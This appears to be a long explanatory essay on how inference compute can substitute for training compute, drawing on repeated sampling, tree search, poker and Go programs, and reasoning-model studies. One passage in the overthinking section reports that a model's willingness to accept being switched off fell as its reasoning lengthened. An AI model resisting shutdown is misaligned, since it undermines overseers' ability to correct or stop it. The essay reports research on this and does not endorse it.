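If something can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the right answer doesn't have to be common. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

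1 − (1 − p)^k

A correct answer that comes up 1% of the time will almost never win a vote. But it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.996% chance in 1,000, and software tests and proof checkers can then pick it out.

Bradley Brown's team found gains of this kind over as many as 10,000 attempts. On programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. At 2024 prices, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

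On the MATH problems, at least one answer was right for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts each and for 98.4% with 10,000. Without an answer key, the best selection method got only 41.4% right. A perfect checker would close that gap by picking out a right answer whenever there was one.

Even automatic checkers make mistakes. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same solution. Of the 122 contest problems, 35 came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

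For questions with no such tests, a second model can score the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that more samples then help only if the scores track correctness. A bad scorer may pick a confident wrong answer from the larger set. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) makes the advantage over majority voting conditional on a stronger verifier. The benefit also depends on the task. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a learned checker cut the error rate on a number puzzle from 24.7% with majority voting to 3.1%. On school mathematics, the checker was right 76.5% of the time, against 75.4% for majority voting.

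OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1, compares all these uses of compute on one test, the 2024 AIME mathematics exam for strong high school students. The model averaged 74% with one chain of thought per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 chains, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000. Going from 74% to 93% took a thousand times as much compute.

### Scoring half-finished answers

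A tree search applies the scorer before an answer is complete, so the model doesn't use tokens finishing hopeless attempts. In one puzzle, a player must make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once. One possible first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. Another first step is 13 + 9 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22, and these can't make 24. In a tree search, the model proposes several such steps, the scorer rates how promising each remaining set of numbers looks, and the search continues only from the best sets.

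There are at most 36 ways to combine two of the four numbers, and at most 18 ways to combine two of the three that remain. A search that kept the five best results of the first step would need up to 36 + 5 × 18 = 126 scores, while a chain of thought that happened to start well would need three lines. The search is worth the extra compute only when the scorer is reliable enough to keep a good step among those five.

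Tree search is the method closest to poker and Go programs, and in 2024 many researchers expected it to explain o1. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), which tried to work out how OpenAI had built o1, made search one of its four components. But the interviewer on Latent Space remarks that DeepSeek didn't find tree search that useful when it built its own reasoning model. Brown says in the same interview that developers had earlier built elaborate systems around GPT-4o to get it to reason, and that reasoning models made these systems unnecessary. A reasoning model often does better without them, given just the question.

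### Agents that work for hours

An agent can act between stretches of reasoning. To fix a program, it reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Every round adds tokens, and the earlier rounds stay in the context, so each new token takes more compute.

The error message matters because it gives the model new information. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that models that simply try again with their earlier answers in view often end up repeating those answers. Earlier work it reviews frequently found no benefit from such retries.

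According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and today's agent systems for days or weeks. Waiting that long becomes a problem. Several agents working in parallel finish sooner, but Brown notes that parallel methods get less out of each unit of compute.

In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he says that a well-organized system of current models can work for weeks before its results on some tests stop improving. The British government's AI Security Institute found that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate agents' abilities.

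### What a reasoning model shares with a poker program

| | Poker program | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Complete | Complete only in formal tasks, such as proofs |
| Simulator | Can play out any line | Can run code; otherwise has only its own predictions |
| Value estimate | Average winnings, worked out from the rules | A learned score or the model's own judgment |
| Defined best answer | An equilibrium strategy | A correct answer to some questions, none to others |
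| Proof that more computing can't hurt | Yes, for safe solving in two-player zero-sum games | None |
| Compute aimed at one situation | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the strongest part of the comparison, and Jones's explanation of why search took so little compute in Hex applies to language models too. The training run had to cover proofs, French grammar and tax law, but a chain of thought about one proof uses compute only on that proof.

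Rules and simulators carry over to programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof, but not to most decisions in the world. Brown gives the example of a robot that breaks something and can't undo it. The robot can try the movement in simulation first, but only if somebody has built a simulator that is accurate enough.

Without a simulator, the model has to judge which line is promising, and Go problems can test how well it does this. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on positions in which a player must find the one move that saves or kills a group of stones. Bai's team turned each chain of thought into a tree of the moves the model considered. The better models reached the right move earlier and stayed with it, but most models divided their effort more like a search with no guidance than like KataGo, a Go program that uses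 a neural network to choose what to examine. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 solved 52% of the easy problems when it had four moves to choose from and 28% when it had to find the candidates itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80% on easy problems with four choices to 19% on hard ones without them. These tests predate the models of late 2026, which may search better.

Whether a question has a defined best answer depends partly on its subject. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, though that answer isn't an equilibrium, and an essay or a piece of advice has neither. Brown warns that the defensive strategy that wins two-player games isn't useful outside them. He doesn't think the lack of a defined best answer rules out progress, and he points to Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports. It does well although nobody can mark a report right or wrong, and Brown argues that people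 can still tell a good report from a mediocre one. That is a reason to expect improvement, but it gives no target for measuring how far a report falls short, whereas in poker exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Language models have no counterpart to safe solving, and researchers have recorded many cases in which longer reasoning made the answers worse.

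In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested models on simple questions with irrelevant details. In a typical one, you have an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many fruits you have despite an added statement about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As its reasoning grew longer, Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were much weaker predictors. Showing the model a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

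The team also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting details, DeepSeek's R1 was 70% accurate on the shortest answers and 30% on the longest. This is weaker evidence that length reduces accuracy, since a model that has already made a mistake may write more while it tries to resolve the contradictions. The Opus 4 experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

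Gema's team designed its questions to bring out the failure, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested more broadly, stopping six reasoning models at various points on four groups of tests and asking for an answer each time. All six kept reasoning past their best point, and their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak. A user couldn't avoid this loss just by stopping at the peak, because finding it requires already knowing the answers.

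One likely cause is that mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that the model never repairs, a chain of 100 steps has no such mistake only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work that explains the rise and fall of accuracy this way, with the error rate depending on how hard each step is. The paper's preferred explanation is that the model's attention can't keep track of enough at once.

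Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer. When Gema's team asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it would accept being switched off, the share of answers in which it accepted fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. For OpenAI's o3, that share rose from 72% to 76%.

### A base model that is good enough

Brown thinks that extra reasoning helps only once a model is fairly capable without it. He told Latent Space that adding reasoning to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have helped very little, and compared it to a pigeon thinking about chess for a thousand years. On No Priors he said that GPT-3 could have done little more with $10 million of inference than with $10.

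Bradley Brown's team had models attempt the same problems many times, and the results give some support to the idea that relevant knowledge matters more than model size. Eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Gemma-2B, which is smaller than the largest Pythia model, solved some. The researchers suspect that Pythia had seen less code in training. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters produced the right final answer to 57% of the MATH problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, which seems to point the other way. But many of those answers are short numbers, and a model that writes enough numbers will get some of them right by luck.

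The condition is probably a matter of degree. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget. Larger models gain more than smaller ones from each extra token on hard, long tasks, but less on easy tasks.

In turn hold'em poker, search lowered exploitability by a larger factor when the blueprint was coarse, because the search could recover the missing details from the rules of the game. But a language model that lacks a concept has no comparable set of rules from which to recover it.

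For the same reason, reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Brown's example is a person's date of birth. A model without web access may narrow it down to a likely decade, but it won't find the day unless it already knows it. Consistent with this, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that switching reasoning on could help, but making it longer brought little further improvement.

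Many people call an ordinary language model "System 1" and a reasoning model "System 2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. Brown objects that these aren't two independent ways to build a model, because a reasoning model needs a capable base model underneath. He concedes that the same may be true of people and pigeons, which weakens the objection. The set of tasks that need extra reasoning can also shrink as models grow. In 2025 he said that GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason at length, still made mistakes at tic-tac-toe, but that a much larger model might play it perfectly without extra reasoning.

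### Search, or an imitation of reasoning?

Some researchers reject the comparison with search altogether. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that writing more tokens before the answer has become a standard way to improve results, but they object to the idea that these tokens resemble the steps a person would take and so reveal how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) goes further and argues that the tokens can improve performance without having a meaning a reader could follow. It suggests that they may work as additions to the question that make a good answer more likely.

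A related doubt is whether a model can reach anything its training didn't contain. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, Francois Chaubard imagines a model that has seen only bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, and says that no amount of computing would lead it to merge sort, a much faster one. Brown agrees that such a model would probably fail, but he answers that real models learn from far more varied data, and that an unlikely discovery is easy to recognize because anyone can see that the list was sorted sooner. His argument is a better case for making many attempts and checking them than for relying on a single chain of reasoning.

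Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this question on a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on 36 squares. They ran 1,404 games among 27 models and extracted the moves considered by the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. Models that considered more moves won more often. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, won more at high reasoning effort than at medium, with nothing else about it changed.

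The gain came from considering more first moves, not from looking further ahead. The models looked fewer than two moves ahead on average, compared with four to six for human players in earlier research. The models did write out some deeper lines, but a formula that ignored those lines predicted their choices better than one that used them. It was right in 1,236 cases where the other formula was wrong, and the reverse happened in 512 cases. When the researchers deleted paragraphs from the reasoning, the choice of move again depended mainly on the shallow ones.

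The models do a limited kind of search. They compare alternatives, and comparing more of them helps, but they largely fail to use the value of a distant position to make the present choice, which is the main thing a chess or poker program does when it looks ahead. Chen's team had to leave out the leading commercial models because their makers show only summaries of the reasoning.

Search may also happen outside the written chain. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that does its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words, and measured the probability it gave each answer to a multiple-choice question at each step. The probability first spread over several answers and then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases the model later switched to another answer, usually the correct one. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options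 with implausible ones, the spread-out phase became 54% shorter. Nobody programmed this behavior, so it shows that training can produce something like search, with alternatives and revisions, though in a model that has no opponent to simulate and no rules to check itself against.

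## How much training is inference worth in a language model?

In Hex, Jones found that a program with a tenth of the training needs about 15 times the search to play equally well. Researchers' estimates of a similar exchange rate in language models range from about 3 to 100, depending on the task, the kind of training and how much training and inference compute the model already uses.

### Curves of equal capability

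Suppose two models both score 70% on a test. One had a long training run and writes short answers, while the other had a shorter run and writes long ones. Each model is a point on a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other. All the points with the same score form a curve of equal capability.

These curves are roughly L-shaped, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a model's error is 1/√T + 1/√I, where T is its training compute and I its inference compute, and the error can be at most 0.2.

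| Training compute | Inference compute needed |
|---|---|
| 900 | 36 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 36 | 900 |
| 25 | No amount is enough |

Cutting training from 900 to 100 multiplies the inference required by 2.8. A much smaller cut, from 100 to 36, multiplies it by another nine. With training at 25, undertraining alone produces all the error allowed, so extra inference can't help. Similarly, no amount of training can reduce the inference required below 25. An exchange rate between training and inference therefore holds only near the point on the curve where it was measured.

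Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fit a formula of this type to 106 language models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each question. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to be right at least once in k attempts. The other letters are constants, including E, the error that remains however much compute the developer uses. Extra attempts shrink only the last term.

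The formula can also help a developer choose which model to train. A common rule, based on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. But a model half the size can make twice as many attempts for the same inference compute. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend training smaller models on more text, and their models trained this way beat models that followed the usual rule. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the advice for much larger ones is an extrapolation. The researchers also count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a checker that can always identify the right attempt.

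### Estimates from before reasoning models

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the early evidence in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates of the widest range over which each technique can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. The table converts these estimates from orders of magnitude. For simplicity, the last column spreads the trade evenly over the whole range.

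| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute | Inference needed for a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training text | 16 times | 5 times | 4 times |
| Tree search in game programs | 40 times | 40 times | 10 times |
| Pruning (deleting less useful parameters) | About 10 times | About 10 times | About 10 times |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 28 times |
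| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that each technique can usually cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They had no figure for chain of thought, which became the main way to use inference compute a year later.

The same Epoch AI article works out how a company should divide its compute at such a rate. Suppose it uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, and that ten times the training would cut inference tenfold. It could then get the same results with 10 units on each, or 20 in total instead of 101. If a tenfold cut in training requires 10^α times the inference, the plan that uses the least compute puts a share α/(1 + α) of it into training. That share is half when the inference must grow 10 times and two thirds when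 it must grow 100 times. Even a large change in the exchange rate therefore moves the best split only a little, as long as the company hasn't reached either end of the L.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviewed improvements made after the main training run. Most raised performance on the relevant tests as much as training with 5 to 30 times the compute would have. Most didn't increase the cost of inference, but some increased it up to about a hundredfold.

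In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, using 500 questions from the MATH test. The larger model answered each question once. The smaller one could either revise its answers repeatedly or search with the help of a model that scored each step. The team sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model got them right in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best method for each level. Choosing methods this way sometimes matched the usual approach of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, while using a quarter of the compute.

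A fair comparison gives both models the same total compute. If the large model has the same training text, it needs 14 times as much compute for training and 14 times as much for each token it writes. The small model can put everything it saves in training into its answers. A training token takes about three times as much compute as a token written in use, so the small model can use

14 + 3 × 13 / R

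times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens written over the model's life divided by the number of training tokens.

| R | Inference compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (little use) | 258 times the normal amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

When the models were used little, the small model usually did better on easy and medium questions. When they were used heavily, it kept its advantage on easy questions but lost it on harder ones. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress, and extra pretraining was a better use of compute.

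The experiment favored the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues used the answer key to sort the questions for this comparison, and they left out the compute for the 2,048 attempts. They also trained the small model specially to revise and score mathematics answers. The larger model got no extra inference or training text, although a developer with 14 times the budget would normally add both.

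Theoretical work also suggests that the value of extra inference depends on task difficulty. In the simplified model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and the scorer is good. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes a case where training also makes each extra attempt more useful. In that case, a developer who assumes a fixed exchange rate between training and inference will train too little.

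### Public test results up to 2026

In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated the exchange rate between training and inference from existing models. The analysis combines test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, which runs many models on the same tests, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

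Among models from every half-year period, those with more training scored higher at every token budget, and extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their best score came at a larger budget than for older models. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1,600,000 / 111,300 is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders. The factor of 14.4 is close to Jones's 15 for Hex, though the match may be a coincidence.

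A larger model also uses more compute per token. If developers divide a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between more parameters and more text, the model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, and each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute. The less-trained model then needs 14.4 times as many tokens but only 14.4 / 3.2 = 4.5 times the inference compute. If the extra training compute all goes into more text, the two models are the same size and the factor stays at 14.4.

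The comparison isn't a controlled experiment either. The models came from different companies at different times, so some of the gap may come from better methods. The training compute figures for most commercial models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, where earlier researchers had found the widest range for trading inference against training.

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner test, since they were released on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, because both models run only part of their network at a time. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well agents handle customers'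 requests, the smaller model gained more. Each rate of gain comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

The gpt-oss results suggest that inference is least effective at replacing training on hard, long tasks, the opposite of what Ruiloba Portilla concludes. If the better-trained model gains more from each extra token, the less-trained model falls further behind as both use more tokens. Inference can make up for missing training on tasks that the smaller model can nearly do already, as Snell's team also found.

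### Reading the o1 charts

Training a reasoning model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and training strengthens the behavior that led to right answers. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, one against reinforcement learning compute and one against inference compute. In both charts, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

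The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such charts make progress look better than it is. Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line on such a chart, from 20% to 80%, as compute grows from 1 unit to 100. Each gain of ten points multiplies the compute by 2.15, so the first takes 1.15 extra units and the last takes 54.

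When Bradley Brown's team drew thousands of answers from ordinary language models, their results also formed a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. The chart therefore can't show that o1 uses compute better than a model that guesses repeatedly, though Ord thinks o1 probably does.

Ord's second example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% and o1 scored 32%. But that version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the test. Because the two models never ran at the same cost, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better training.

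Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of the o1 charts. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

About three times as much inference is enough to make up for a tenfold cut in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later charts are broadly consistent with this. On another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from o1's early training to the end of o3's. o3 had about ten times the reinforcement learning of o1 and needed a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed a third as many tokens as o3, which fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning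 as o3. But Ord has no separate evidence of that tenfold increase, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little support.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helped o1 and its successors mainly by letting them use longer chains of thought. In a comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model was only slightly better than the earlier one when their chains were the same length. Most of its advantage came from using chains about 30 times as long.

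Developers still had good reason to expand reinforcement learning, because they started with so little of it. If the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount, it saved two thirds of the tokens for only about 9% more training compute. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025.

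Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement between successive GPT models, each of which had about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Ord assumes that this equals about 1,000 times the inference, and so about a million times the reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on that assumption. At Jones's rate for Hex, which Ord cites, 100 times the training equals 15 × 15 = 225 times the search. Squaring that gives about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning, one twentieth of Ord's figure. Ord also gives a wide range in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where ten times the inference is often worth between 3 and 10 times the pretraining.

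### How reliable is the figure of 10,000?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, more inference often improves results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before. An exchange rate can't describe those cases, because they lie beyond the end of the L. The article also says that the cost of the inference needed for a given level of capability falls quickly.

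Its main objection is that the figure of 10,000 rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. This is only partly right, because Ord also reproduces a later version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirms that both charts cover a factor of about 100 in compute. The small number of points is still a problem, as is the reliance on mathematics tests from one company.

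The article also argues that better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. It cites ScaleRL, a training method from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which gained more than twice as much as the common method GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI has since doubled its own rate, reinforcement learning and inference would be equally effective, and Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has. The ScaleRL gain may not carry over to OpenAI's models, because the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3 and OpenAI's early method may already have been better than GRPO.

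Other developers have published the shape of their training curves, but not enough data to repeat Ord's comparison. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 improved along a straight line on a logarithmic axis over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The ScaleRL paper fits an S-shaped curve with constants for its ceiling, midpoint and steepness. When fitted to the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve closely predicted the final result.

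Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked such predictions from fitted curves against performance later in training, and found that their accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. An estimate that multiplies compute by 10,000 or a million also depends on the trend holding over that very wide range.

Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can change how much a language model gains from extra inference. They used it to train a Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, training typically made a single answer more likely to be right but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original, so it was less likely to find an unusual one that worked.

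On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. A user who can generate only one answer is therefore better off with the trained model in both cases, but one who can check a thousand answers may do better with the original on some tests.

### Why the poker figure is so much larger

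With 20 seconds of search per hand, Modicum matched a poker program that had 2,900 times its training compute, and Brown's extrapolation gives a factor of 100,000. For language models without an easy way to check answers, the usual estimates are closer to a factor of ten.

| Comparison | Training compute replaced | Extra inference used | Inference needed for a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|---|
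| Hex (Jones) | 200 times | 512 times | 15 times |
| Science questions (MIRI) | 10 times | 14 times, in tokens | 14 times, in tokens |
| o1's reinforcement learning (Ord) | 10,000 times | 100 times | 3 times |
| Poker (Modicum) | 2,900 times | From a table lookup to 80 core-seconds per hand | Depends on the lookup |

Modicum's opponent used almost no inference compute. If it took a thousandth of a second on one core to look up its moves for a hand, Modicum used 80,000 times as much. Spread evenly over the 2,900-fold saving in training, that is about 26 times the inference for each tenfold cut. If the lookup took a millionth of a second, it would be about 190 times. By this measure, poker search was no more efficient than extra inference in a language model. Search replaced so much training because the programs had never used this kind of compute before, and they kept improving over a very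 wide range of it. A language model already does billions of operations for every token it writes, so it starts much further along that range.

The poker figure also depends on how little the extra training achieved. A program that stores its strategy in a table learns nothing about one group of hands from another, and in the game of turn hold'em, using a hundred times as many groups only halved exploitability. When training brings such small gains, matching any improvement from search takes a huge multiple of the training. Likewise, Ord's figure of 10,000 is large because o1 gained little from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Pretraining is harder to replace with inference because a neural network can use what it learns from one text on many others.

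More search also keeps helping for longer in poker because the rules give the exact payoff of every line of play it examines. The closest match among language models is making many attempts and checking them with little compute. For that case, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that inference could replace a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, not far below Modicum's 2,900-fold. When checking takes a lot of compute, their estimate falls to 10-fold.

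## Can what the search finds be trained back into the system?

A program that searches during play has to search again at every move, and it usually discards the results. AlphaZero, the DeepMind method that Jones applied to Hex, also searches while it trains. Its network learns to predict, without searching, the move that the search took hundreds of simulations to find, and the next search starts from the improved network.

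### The loop in AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how one round works. In each position, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows moves that the network rates highly until it reaches a new position for the network to judge. Moves that keep looking good attract more simulations, so a move's share of the simulations is a better guide than the network's first guess. The program chooses its moves according to these shares. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to reduce

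loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v the network's estimate of it, π the search's share for each move and p the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search gives them 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 simulations. Those shares are 25%, 70% and 5%, so training raises the network's probability for the second move. When a similar position comes up, the network favors that move from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

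In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Nearly all the hardware was used for search, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips playing the training games and 64 newer-generation chips updating the network.

The loop can also produce stronger play than learning from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network on expert human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting from random play.

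After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was still 2,130 Elo points weaker than the program with search. Toby Ord writes in his Forethought essay on inference scaling that training had levelled off by then because the network could no longer get much better at predicting the search's results. Training had moved much of the search's skill into the network, but a large part still had to be computed at every move.

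### ReBeL

AlphaZero's method fails in poker because a position there has no value of its own. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues built in 2020, runs the same loop over public belief states, in which the probabilities of each player's possible hands are part of the position. In poker, it works as follows:

1. Start from the belief state at the beginning of the hand, when all private cards are equally likely, and build the subgame that runs to the end of the betting round.
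2. Make T passes of counterfactual regret minimization over this subgame. As in DeepStack, the value network estimates the hands at the stopping points again on every pass.
3. Average the value of each hand at the start of the subgame over all the passes, and add the averages to the value network's training data.
4. Pick one pass at random and play by its strategies until a stopping point. One player makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that the network also learns about unusual situations. The belief state at the stopping point becomes the start of the next subgame.
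5. Repeat until the hand ends, then deal another. Training keeps updating the network, and later searches use the new version.

A second network learns the strategies that the searches find. It gives later searches a better starting point, much as AlphaZero's move probabilities do.

Against a real opponent, ReBeL has no access to the other player's strategy, so it can't compute the belief state exactly. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors counts double, a search might find that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. A second player who took these figures as exact would always play paper, and would lose two points a round to a first player who always chose scissors. ReBeL avoids this by picking one pass of its search at random, without revealing which, and assuming that both players follow the strategies from that pass. Its replies vary with the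 pass and average out to an equilibrium strategy. Unlike re-solving, this method needs no opt-out payoffs.

Brown and colleagues prove convergence for two-player zero-sum games. If the network stored the latest value of each belief state perfectly and self-play went on indefinitely, its errors would be at most C/√T, where C depends on the game. If the errors are at most δ, no player can gain more than

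C₁δ + C₂/√T

by departing from the strategy that ReBeL plays. (The paper's statement of the theorem also multiplies the second term by δ. Its proof doesn't support this, and even a perfect value network couldn't make up for a search that stopped after a few passes.)

The table compares ReBeL's results in full no-limit hold'em with those of two earlier programs, in mbb per hand with one standard error.

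| Opponent | ReBeL | Modicum | Libratus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | 11 ± 5 | No match |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | 6 ± 3 | 63 ± 14 |
| Dong Kim, a leading professional | 165 ± 69 | No match | 29 ± 78 |

ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Kim, averaging less than two seconds a hand. Its win was statistically significant, but it did much worse against Baby Tartanian8 than Libratus did, so it wasn't clearly the strongest poker program.

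ReBeL needed much less poker knowledge. It didn't sort hands into groups, and its designers supplied little beyond a short list of bet sizes. Learning from its own games was essential. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. But the loop didn't save training compute. ReBeL used 90 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate training data, and another machine to train the networks. Even an hour on that hardware is far more computation than the 700 core hours used to compute Modicum's blueprint.

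### Learning from successful reasoning

A language model can run a similar loop on questions whose answers a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed open account in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from a model that had only learned to predict text and had it write 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. Each answer's training signal was its reward minus the average reward of the 16 answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

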